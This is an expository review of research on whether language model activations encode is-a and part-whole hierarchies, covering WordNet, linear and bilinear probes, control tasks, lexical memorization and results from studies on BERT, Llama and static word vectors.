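# Linear probing of hierarchical concept relations in language model representations

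## Concept hierarchies, model activations and linear probes

Many everyday concepts form hierarchies. A poodle is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal; a wheel is part of a car. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text, without being given these hierarchies explicitly. If what a model has learned about dogs and animals is visible anywhere, it is in the vectors (long lists of numbers) that the model computes as it processes text. Linear probing tests whether these vectors contain a particular piece of information in a simple form. A researcher collects the vectors for many words, labels each word (for example, as animal or not animal), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If the classifier labels new words correctly, the vectors contain information about the label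 that a weighted sum can extract.

### Is-a and part-whole relations

In an is-a relation such as "a dog is an animal", the more general term (animal) is the hypernym and the more specific term (dog) is the hyponym. The relation is transitive, so if every poodle is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then every poodle is a mammal. It is also asymmetric, so because a dog is a kind of mammal, a mammal is not a kind of dog. Cao, Yamada and colleagues note in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) that asymmetric relations usually have a reverse relation, and the reverse of hypernymy is hyponymy. A relation that is both transitive and asymmetric is called a strict partial order, and this one is partial because some pairs, such as dog and cat, are unordered.

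In a part-whole relation the part is the meronym and the whole is the holonym. Wheel is a meronym of car. Here the logic is less tidy. Philosophers usually treat parthood as transitive, and plenty of chains behave that way: a feather is part of a wing, a wing is part of a bird, and a feather is part of a bird. But a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, and it sounds wrong to call the branch part of the forest. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, take their explanation from a 1987 classification by Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, which splits "part of" into six relations:

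| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle, cup |
| Member of a collection | tree, forest |
| Portion of a mass | slice, pie |
| Stuff of an object | gin, martini |
| Feature of an activity | paying, shopping |
| Place in an area | oasis, desert |

On this account, transitivity holds only when every link in the chain is the same kind of part-whole relation. A branch is a component of a tree, but a tree is a member of a forest, so it does not follow that the branch is part of the forest. The linguist D. A. Cruse held instead that attachment blocks transitivity. Fingers are part of the hand, but the hand is attached to the arm, so for Cruse the fingers do not count as parts of the arm. Cao and colleagues class the part-whole relation as not transitive.

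The direction of the relation is on firmer ground. If the wheel is part of the car, the car is not part of the wheel, and this holds for all six kinds. (Proietti and Lenci call the property antisymmetry, because in formal theories each thing also counts as a part of itself. For two different things it comes to the same as asymmetry.)

English wording adds to the confusion. "The dog is part of the mammals" uses part-whole wording for an is-a relation, and "Mary has a son" has the same form as "the car has a wheel". So a study of "the" part-whole relation may well cover several relations at once, and a weak result can come from the mix of word pairs as much as from the model.

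### WordNet

Researchers usually take their reference hierarchy from WordNet, a hand-built database of English begun at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that share one sense. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) counted more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses, with about 17% of words having more than one sense. *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python toolkit NLTK, lists eight synsets for "dog", including the animal, the frankfurter, the andiron and the verb "to chase". "Car" covers automobiles, railway cars, cable cars, elevator cars and the gondola of an airship. These multiple senses cause trouble because WordNet attaches its is-a and part-whole links to senses, whereas a model receives only a word's spelling and any context.

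The 1987 classification has six kinds of part-whole link, while WordNet has three: components (brim, hat), substances (gin, martini) and members (ship, fleet). For is-a links, Miller remarked that a synset usually has only one hypernym, which arranges the nouns into a hierarchy.

A WordNet synset usually has one parent, but dog has two, canine and domestic animal. WordNet is therefore a graph, and drawing it as a tree means leaving out some links. The path from dog through canine continues through carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate, and reaches animal in seven steps. The path through domestic animal reaches it in two. The root, a synset named "entity", is another six steps above animal. The level of dog, meaning its number of steps from the root, is therefore either 13 or 8, and NLTK has separate functions for the longest and the shortest path. A study that tests whether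 a model encodes level has to choose one of them.

WordNet is also only one way of organizing concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that models can form concepts that do not match existing hierarchies. If so, a test against WordNet would underrate the models. Princeton no longer develops WordNet, but a community project, Open English Wordnet, continues it. The project's 2025 edition moved proper nouns to a separate resource, so two studies that both report results "on WordNet" may not have used the same graph.

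### Tokens, activations and unembedding vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The vector a layer computes for a token is the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, according to Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *What are They Thinking?*.

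The starting vector for "dog" is the same in every text, but its later activations can differ because the layers mix in information from other tokens (only earlier ones, in models of this type). The token can therefore have different activations in "The dog barked" and "I ate a hot dog". Abdelwahab and colleagues tried two common ways to get one vector for a whole passage: taking the activation of the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and averaging the activations of all tokens.

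At the end of the stack the model has to choose a next token. Each token in its vocabulary has a second fixed vector, the unembedding vector, and the model compares the last activation with all of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the rule as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y)),

where x is the text so far, y is a candidate token and emb(x) is the final activation. The dot means: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. Softmax turns the results into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the final activation is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has just two tokens, "dog" with unembedding vector (1, 1) and "car" with (−1, 1). The products come to 3 and −1, and the probabilities to about 98% and 2%.

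Some research on hierarchies uses activations, which reflect a word in a context at one stage of the computation. Other research uses unembedding vectors, which reflect how the model treats a word as a possible output, regardless of context.

### The linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept takes an activation h and computes

score = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single constant. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then squeezes the score into a value between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives exactly 0.5, and the usual rule is to read anything above 0.5 as "concept present". Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels as well as they can, and leaves the model itself untouched.

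Take a made-up model whose activations have two numbers, and a probe for "animal" with w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

| Word | Activation | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| dog | (1.8, 0.4) | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| car | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| wheel | (0.2, 1.5) | −2.1 | 0.11 |

When plotted, the probe is a straight line that separates the animals from the vehicle terms with 100% accuracy. Its margin for a word is the word's distance from the line, which equals the size of the score divided by the length of w (about 2.24), so poodle has a margin of 1.12 and car only 0.45. Papers report all of these quantities as signs of how strongly a model represents a concept, but a probe can classify every word correctly even when most of them lie close to the line. The vector w is also a candidate concept direction, since moving an activation along it raises the score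 faster than moving the same distance in any other direction.

A common input for probing a relation between two words is the offset, the difference between their vectors, such as wheel − car. Using the offset fixes some of the probe's logical properties before training. Suppose the probe has no bias term b and accepts a pair (x, y) when w·(x − y) is above zero. Swapping the words flips the sign, so the probe can never accept both "wheel is part of car" and "car is part of wheel". And because (branch − tree) + (tree − forest) = branch − forest, a probe that accepts branch–tree and tree–forest must also accept branch–forest. This transitivity is correct for is-a relations, but it forces errors on a mixed set of part-whole relations, not all of which are transitive.

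Probes take little compute to run, which makes them attractive as monitors. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe for the concept of ambition and tracked its output word by word through short stories. The output rose above 0.5 when a passage turned to someone's ambitions and fell again afterwards. A monitor for a broad concept should also fire on its subtypes, so a probe for "weapon" that doesn't fire on "crossbow" misses part of what it is meant to detect. This is the practical reason to ask whether probe scores follow the order of a hierarchy.

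### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes each concept as a direction in its activation space, so that an activation is a sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If so, a weighted sum of an activation's components should be enough to detect a concept, and adding the concept's vector to the activation should be enough to introduce it.

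*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the sum as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims about how much of a model's knowledge fits this formula. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features.

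Their remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. An experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the feature must be specified. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained on the same model to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. Had the researchers tested only black and white, they might have concluded that the model did not encode the board linearly. Probes could miss a concept hierarchy in the same way if the categories an experimenter takes from WordNet differ slightly from the ones the model has formed.

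Mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, where the softmax formula holds, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Why a probe needs controls

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can split 4,097 points into any two groups, as long as the points have no special alignment. It can therefore classify 2,000 training words perfectly even if their vectors are random. Only accuracy on new examples shows whether the probe has found a pattern that generalizes, and memorization can raise even that accuracy if words from the training set reappear in the test set.

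Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can score by memorizing words. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They called the gap between the two tasks selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached nearly its whole score by memorization. Linear probes were also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly less selective.

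Measuring selectivity is still standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, treats a high value as evidence that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This slightly overstates what selectivity shows. Random labels reveal when a probe memorizes, but not when it relies on something that merely correlates with the property. For instance, general words such as "animal" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "poodle", so a probe for generality that actually responds to word frequency would easily pass this control.

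Other controls keep the labels but replace the vectors, for example by running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can recover a good deal even from these random features, so the fair baseline is often higher than chance. Abdelwahab and colleagues scrambled the input tokens and, in a separate run, the labels. They also compressed the activations. Their probes kept good accuracy with fewer than 80 parameters, which leaves little room for memorizing thousands of examples.

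For word pairs, the most informative test of a probe uses words that don't appear in its training data. If "dog" appears in training only in true is-a pairs, the probe can label every pair containing "dog" as true and still seem to detect the relation. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues of BERT, a Google language model. A hypernymy (is-a) probe in that study scored above 0.90 when one word of each test pair had appeared in the training data, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new.

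### Decodable information and used information

If a probe passes all of these checks, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. In an experiment that Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

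Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which a probe can test, from whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to test. The experimenter changes the activation along the supposed concept direction and checks whether the output changes as expected. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, is the simplest version. If the model uses a direction for "animal", moving an activation along it should make animal words more likely as the next token and leave unrelated choices mostly unchanged. If nothing happens, the probe may have found a by-product of the input. A monitor built on such a probe could still help flag what a text is about, but it would be a poor guide to what the model will do.

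## Classifiers that name the relation between two words

The most direct test for an is-a or part-whole relation is to give a probe the vectors of two words and have it classify the relation between them. The correct label is hypernymy for poodle–dog and hyponymy for dog–poodle. Researchers built such classifiers years before today's language models, using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They learned early on that a high score can be misleading.

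### How a probe can succeed by recognizing single words

When training and test pairs share words (lexical overlap), a classifier can score well by remembering single words. Levy and colleagues named this shortcut lexical memorization in 2015. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) gives the example of a classifier that, after training on animal–cat, animal–dog and animal–pig, accepts any pair that starts with "animal".

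*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) reports that, on a standard collection of word pairs, the best classifier separated is-a pairs from random pairs almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.995 out of 1. The experimenters then added 139 false pairs, each matching a specific word with a general word from another pair, such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon. The classifier accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell to 0.575. An untrained measure that compares the contexts in which the two words occur improved slightly on the same pairs, from 0.818 to 0.882.

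More training data would not have solved this, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a linear classifier receives the two vectors joined end to end, or the offset between them. Either way its score splits into a part that depends only on the first word, a part that depends only on the second, and a constant. It follows that

score(rifle, weapon) + score(salmon, animal) = score(rifle, animal) + score(salmon, weapon),

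because both sides add up the same parts. If the classifier accepts the two true pairs, the left side is above zero. Then at least one score on the right is above zero too, and the classifier accepts a false pair. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) describes the same limit in words: such methods learn only whether each word fits its own slot in the relation.

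The usual safeguard is a lexical split, which gives the training and test sets separate vocabularies. This discards a lot of data, because every pair with one word in each vocabulary must be removed, as *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) notes. It may also fail to remove the shortcut. *Hypernyms under Siege* reports that performance did not fall dramatically under a lexical split when the training sets stayed large, and explains that general words lie close together. For example, "device" was in the training set and "appliance" in the test set, and a classifier that has learned where "device" lies will also treat "appliance" as a typical hypernym.

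### Two tests on BERT

In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment in which a hypernymy probe on BERT fell close to chance when both words were new to the probe. They trained the probe on BERT's activations for words in Wikipedia sentences to decide whether the second word was a hypernym of the first. The data had only nine hypernyms, including bird, fish, vehicle and tool. The false pairs were deliberately hard, so "robin" might be paired with "fish" but not with "tool". The probe passed both vectors, their difference and their elementwise product through a hidden layer, so it was not linear and the algebra above does not apply to it.

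| Vectors | Hypernym seen in training, hyponym new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Best static vectors | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4% | 47.5% |

Chance is 50%. (Cao and colleagues, in their summary of the experiment, have the roles reversed, with the hypernym as the new word in the easy condition.)

The bottom row rules out the simplest form of lexical memorization. A probe given only the hypernym did no better than guessing, so the full probe must have used the hyponym as well. A likely explanation for the 92.8% is that the probe learned a separate detector for each category in its training data, such as birds or vehicles, and the second word determined which detector applied. Such a probe can handle a bird that was not in the training data, but it has no detector for a new category, which is where the accuracy collapsed.

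Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain no systematic hypernymy function that a probe of this kind can find. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap suggests, because the dataset has only nine hypernyms and some were held out for testing. The probe had to learn a general relation from a handful of general terms, and it might have failed on any vectors. BERT's own answers do support the conclusion, though. The experimenters had it complete sentences such as "A robin is a ___" by choosing among the nine categories. Its first choice for "cars are ___", for example, was "trees". Of 576 words, it was right for 67.5% in the singular and 44.1% in the plural, but for only 36.6% in both forms.

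*Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?* (Lin and Ng, 2022) tested transitivity on chains of three senses from WordNet, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact, using BERT's activations for the words in WordNet's example sentences. The probe, which had no weights to train, joined the two vectors of a test pair, found the most similar pair in the training set and copied its label. Accuracy was 72.6% overall and 65.2% on the true is-a pairs. When the probe labelled both links of a chain as is-a, it also labelled the pair of first and last senses as is-a 82.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for all chains.

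The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% looks like partial transitivity, but slot matching could also produce it. If the probe accepts humanoid–automaton, then "humanoid" probably resembles the specific words in the training pairs. If it accepts automaton–artifact, then "artifact" probably resembles the general ones. Both resemblances make the probe more likely to accept humanoid–artifact, even without any reasoning from link to link. Lin and Ng do not mention a lexical split, and words near the top of WordNet appear in many chains. Cao and colleagues also object that the training data contained indirect pairs as well as direct ones, so the probe could learn the long links from examples. They raise the same objection to a 2021 study by Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto.

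### Probes on a sentence that contains both words

More recently, Diera and Scherp (2026) gave the model both words in the same sentence. Their paper, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compares Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6, 12 and 32 layers. They used WordNet to collect 1,000 pairs each for synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and split them so that the training and test sets shared no words. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". At every layer, they averaged the activations of all tokens in the sentence and trained a linear probe to sort these averages into the five classes. The probe received a single vector per sentence, so any information in it about the relation came from the model processing the two words together.

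| Best layer | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

With five classes of equal size, random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. Accuracy rises with model size for every relation. Averaged over all of Llama's layers, accuracy is lowest for hypernymy, at 0.66 compared with 0.72 for synonymy, although Diera and Scherp describe synonymy as the hardest relation throughout.

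The paper also reports that the information is concentrated in the middle layers. Part of the evidence is a "center of mass", the average layer number weighted by accuracy, which lies near the middle of the stack for all relations. But it would lie there for any probe whose accuracy hardly changes from layer to layer, and here the best layer's accuracy is only a few points above the average in most cases. The position of the best layer was also uncertain. A safer reading is that the relations can be decoded almost anywhere in the stack, with no layer standing out.

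To test for direction, Diera and Scherp swapped the words in the test sentences. This changes the correct label from hypernymy to hyponymy, or the reverse, while unrelated pairs stay unrelated. These test sets left out synonyms and antonyms, which helps explain the higher starting values.

| Original order → swapped | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
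| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy and by 0.24 to 0.29 for hyponymy. If the activations encoded direction cleanly, swapping would barely lower accuracy, so at least some of the probe's success came from cues that do not depend on word order. For instance, the two sets of pairs might differ in how general their words are on average.

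The paper interprets the larger drop as a sign that models favor hypernymy over hyponymy, but this is less clear. The table's caption suggests that the rows follow each pair's original relation. If so, the swapped hyponymy pairs are now hypernymy pairs, and the 0.65 measures how well the probe recognized *hypernymy* in them. The paper's examples do not settle this, because dog → animal is labeled hypernymy in the description of the dataset, while "The word animal relates to dog" has that label in the description of the swap test. The asymmetry is consistent across three models, but which relation is more fragile depends on how these labels were assigned.

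In a second set of experiments, Diera and Scherp looked for smaller units behind the probe's decisions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained a probe on these features and selected those with the largest weights for each relation (256 for Llama). They then either added the selected features to activations from unrelated pairs or deleted them from activations from related pairs.

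In Llama, adding the hypernymy features raised the share of unrelated pairs that the probe classified as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Adding the hyponymy features raised the share classified as hyponymy by 75 points. Deleting features changed a correct classification to an incorrect one in 35% of hypernymy pairs and 41% of hyponymy pairs. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. All the effects were small in GPT-2 and unstable in Pythia. The paper infers that Llama spreads hypernymy over many redundant features while hyponymy depends on a compact set, although the deletion results for the two relations were similar.

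All these effects are changes in the probe's output. Removing the inputs that a linear probe weights most heavily is bound to change its score, and the experiment did not check whether Llama's next-word predictions also changed. The probe was also sensitive to wording. Accuracy averaged over layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47 on the unfamiliar sentence "A occurs with B", though the best layer still reached 0.92.

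### Bilinear probes

The model in that study could work out the relation while reading the sentence. A stricter question is whether the relation is already present in the geometry, so that one can recover it from two activations computed in separate texts. A linear probe on the joined vectors is no use here because of the slot problem. A bilinear probe avoids it by multiplying the two vectors together:

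score = e_wᵀ W_r e_v.

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors of the two words, and W_r is a square table of weights for relation r. The formula multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, weights each product by the matching entry of W_r, and sums the results.

In a made-up example, the first number in each vector marks weapon terms and the second marks animal terms, so "rifle" and "weapon" are both (1, 0) and "salmon" and "animal" are both (0, 1). If W_r has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), rifle–weapon and salmon–animal both score 1, while rifle–animal and salmon–weapon both score −1. The sign of the score classifies all four pairs correctly, which no linear probe on joined vectors could do.

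This particular table is symmetric, so it gives weapon–rifle the same score as rifle–weapon. W_r has to be asymmetric to capture direction. Swapping the words has the same effect as transposing the table (exchanging its rows and columns), so transposing a table for hypernymy should produce one for hyponymy.

The method comes from work on knowledge graphs, where it is called RESCAL. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that it can find relations that other probes miss. They trained small language models from scratch on invented family facts, with relations such as husband, mother and son, and withheld some of the facts. Some of the models learned to infer the missing ones. In one such model, a bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while a probe that modeled each relation as a fixed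 offset and another that used a linear map from one person to the other stayed near or below the baseline of one third. The tables also passed the transposition test: the transposed table for "husband" worked for "wife". In a model that could not infer the missing facts, none of the probes found a coherent structure. Eight family relations in a closed world are very different from WordNet, but the result does show that an offset probe's failure is weak evidence against a relation.

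### A bilinear probe for six relations

Cao and colleagues applied bilinear probes to ordinary English nouns, with the most careful controls of any study in this group. They used text from SemCor, 352 articles in which annotators have marked the WordNet sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. These annotations largely remove ambiguity between word senses. The main language models were Llama-3.1-8B, the BERT-like ModernBERT, and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. For each pair of nouns, the probe computed one bilinear score per relation and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The seven possible labels were hypernymy, hyponymy, holonymy, meronymy, synonymy, antonymy and "unrelated".

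Each W_r for Llama is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with almost 17 million weights, but the data contain only 3,571 distinct sense pairs for hypernymy. A probe this large could memorize a great deal, so the design rules out shortcuts one at a time.

The training and test data are split by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. If body–leg is in the training set, no test pair contains "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". Pairs whose words occur in the same sentence are excluded, because the shared context might reveal the relation. An earlier study by Limisiewicz and Mareček, which found a strong geometric trace of hypernymy in BERT, had used only such pairs. The training set contains only direct links, and if the data includes robin–bird as hypernymy, it does not include bird–robin as hyponymy, so any sign of transitivity or direction must come from the vectors rather than from examples.

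Finally, Cao and colleagues trained the same probe on random vectors. It could learn nothing from these except how common each label is. They subtracted its score from that of the real probe and report the difference as the corrected score. The underlying measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "hypernymy" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true hypernymy pairs that it finds). These are the results for Llama, the best of the models on all four hierarchical relations:

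| The second word is the first word's | Raw F1 | Corrected F1 | Raw direction score | Corrected direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | .49 | .25 | .25 | .18 |
| hyponym | .46 | .22 | .25 | .17 |
| holonym | .32 | .27 | .07 | .07 |
| meronym | .26 | .21 | .07 | .07 |

Hypernymy scores well above holonymy before the correction but slightly below it afterward, at .25 against .27. The order changes because the data contain about four times as many examples of hypernymy, so the random-vector probe reaches .24 on it and only .05 on holonymy. A perfect probe would therefore get a corrected score of .76 for hypernymy and .95 for holonymy, and hypernymy scores higher as a share of these maximums. The 186,536 holonymy examples are also repeated occurrences of just 353 pairs of senses. The corrected scores are therefore not enough to conclude that Llama represents wholes more clearly than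 hypernyms.

The scores show that Llama's final activations contain some information about all four relations that carries over to new words. Static vectors from fastText, an older method, scored only .12 to .14. No single bilinear rule sorts the relations well across nouns of every kind, but the model may still represent them.

One reason is that the same probe had to handle all seven labels. Every hypernymy pair that it mistook for synonymy counted as an error, whereas a probe that only had to tell hypernymy from unrelated pairs might have done much better. The relations may also be encoded differently in different domains, as Proietti and Lenci found for part-whole pairs, and a single rule for all nouns would blur those differences. The choice of layer could be another reason, since the main scores come from the last layer, where the model is about to predict the next word. Cao and colleagues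 also tested other layers, but they averaged activations over large groups of them, which could hide a relation that is clearest in one or two layers. They covered only single-word nouns, in texts written before the 1970s.

The scores could also be too high. The unrelated pairs were random combinations, and the test included no equivalent of rifle–animal. A lemma split does not stop a probe from learning the region where general words lie, and the bilinear formula does not completely rule this out. If all activations share a nearly constant component, the probe can multiply the second vector by it and so score that word alone. A probe could then label a pair as hypernymy partly because its second word looks general. Ravichander and colleagues' single-word baseline would have shown how much of the .25 comes from this.

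### Direction and distance

The direction score counts a hypernymy pair as correct only if the probe labels it "hypernymy" in one order and "hyponymy" in the other. Llama's raw score of .25 means that a quarter of these pairs were correct. For part-whole pairs, the figure was 7%.

A rough calculation suggests that the probe's answers for the two word orders were largely independent. The raw F1 scores for hypernymy and hyponymy multiply to .23 (.49 × .46), and those for holonymy and meronymy multiply to .08 (.32 × .26), close to the observed direction scores of .25 and .07. The comparison is only approximate because F1 is not the probability of a correct answer. If the table for hyponymy had been the transpose of the one for hypernymy, and the other tables had matched in the same way, swapping the two words would always have changed the answer to the inverse relation, and the direction score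 would have equaled the recall. The probe seems to have learned hypernymy and hyponymy largely as two separate patterns.

To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues trained the probe on single steps and then tested it on pairs two to nine steps apart in WordNet, such as robin and animal. They dropped pairs with more than one possible distance, which would exclude dog and animal because WordNet connects them by both a short and a long path. Llama's corrected scores stayed above .10 from two to six steps and then declined, ending below zero for hypernymy at nine steps. Across all distances, they averaged .15 for hypernymy and .12 for hyponymy. ModernBERT averaged .11 and .06, while LLaDA and the static vectors had negative averages, meaning they did worse than random vectors.

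Lin and Ng's results had hardly changed between one and four steps, probably because their probe had examples of long links to compare with, while the probe in the newer study had none. Unlike "is a kind of", the relation "is the direct parent of" is not transitive, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained only on direct parents to accept a distant ancestor. The decline therefore shows that distant pairs look different from adjacent ones in Llama's activations, but not whether Llama treats the relation as transitive. Cao and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentences from their data. "Gyms" and "buildings" both occur in contexts that suggest a physical structure, whereas "objects" appears in a list with words, persons and animals, in a sentence that doesn't suggest a gym.

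### The word itself and its context

Cao and colleagues also tried to measure how much the probes depend on the word itself and how much on its context. To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask in ModernBERT and LLaDA. Llama processes text from left to right and has no mask, so they used the activation of the preceding token instead. To remove the context, they changed attention, the mechanism that mixes in information from other tokens, so that every token attended either only to itself or to all tokens equally. They trained new probes on the altered activations and recorded how far the corrected scores fell.

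| Loss in corrected F1 (without the word / without the context) | Llama-3.1-8B | ModernBERT | LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | .17 / .06 | .11 / .15 | .12 / .17 |
| Hyponymy | .17 / .04 | .07 / .14 | .04 / .10 |
| Holonymy | .15 / .10 | .03 / .13 | .03 / .15 |
| Meronymy | .08 / .07 | .03 / .12 | .00 / .13 |

Llama's probes depend mostly on the word itself, while ModernBERT's and LLaDA's depend mostly on the context. (Two passages in the paper's results section state the opposite, but the abstract and conclusion agree with the numbers.) The authors attribute this difference to training, since ModernBERT and LLaDA learn to fill in gaps from the text on both sides and Llama learns to predict the next word from the text before it. The method may exaggerate the difference, because when the word is removed, Llama's probe has only the preceding text, while the other two still have the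 rest of the sentence.

The word matters even more for distant pairs, such as "gym" and "object". Removing the word lowered Llama's transitivity score by .24 for hypernymy and .20 for hyponymy, while removing the context raised it by .07 and .08, respectively. The link between such pairs in Llama's activations comes from the words themselves, and the surrounding sentence makes it harder to find.

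## Tests for a single is-a or part-of direction

Subtracting one word's vector from another's is a much simpler way to relate two words than a bilinear probe, which has millions of weights. If a language model encoded "part of" as a single direction, then wheel − car, wing − bird and petal − flower would point the same way, and one vector could represent the relation. For both is-a and part-of, researchers have mostly found many directions instead of one.

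### The leave-one-out test

Suppose there are n word pairs, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors for the part and the whole in pair i (or for the hyponym and the hypernym). To test pair i, the experimenter averages the offsets of all the other pairs and measures how far the offset of pair i extends along that average:

d₋ᵢ = average of (xⱼ − yⱼ) over all pairs j ≠ i

alignmentᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ) · d₋ᵢ / ‖d₋ᵢ‖

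The double bars denote vector length. The average excludes pair i so that its offset is not compared partly with itself. The experimenter then measures the alignment for offsets between random words, where the scores should scatter around zero. If the relation has its own direction, the real pairs should score clearly higher.

A linear probe can identify which word in a pair names the part even when the offsets between parts and wholes don't share a direction. With the made-up offsets wheel − car = (1, 5) and wing − bird = (1, −5), a probe with weights (1, 0) gives both pairs a score of 1, or −1 if the words are swapped, so it always gets the order right. But the offsets point in nearly opposite directions, with a dot product of 1 − 25 = −24. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, where a classifier may separate the values of a concept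 even when no consistent direction leads from one value to the other.

### Is-a and part-of in analogy questions

The offset method became popular through analogy questions. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word vector, ideally "queen". Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader collection of such questions, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and accepts several answers where appropriate, so both "mammal" and "canine" count as hypernyms of "dog". These are the results for static vectors based on word co-occurrence, with ranges that cover seven sizes of context window:

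| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms, animals | cat, feline | 6–11% |
| Hypernyms, other | plum, fruit | 4–5% |
| Hyponyms | bag, pouch | 4–10% |
| Part-whole, substance | sea, water | 4–5% |
| Part-whole, member | player, team | 0–2% |
| Part-whole, component | car, engine | 3–4% |
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | 69–79% |

The scores for is-a and part-whole relations are very low, but the test is strict. The program has to pick an acceptable word from a vocabulary of about 300,000, and a near miss counts as a failure. The test also relies on the offset of a single example pair, which may reflect quirks of those two words. For example, "queen" is also the name of a band.

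Averaging the offsets of many pairs should cancel the quirks of individual words. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried this on BATS. With GloVe, a common set of static vectors, averaging raised accuracy on encyclopedic relations such as capitals from 31.5% to 44.8%. On the lexical relations, which include is-a and part-whole along with synonyms and antonyms, accuracy rose only from 10.9% to 13.0%, so these quirks are not the main problem. Another method, which combined a classifier for the right kind of answer with similarity to the question word, reached 16.8%, which shows that the vectors held some of the information in a form other than a constant offset.

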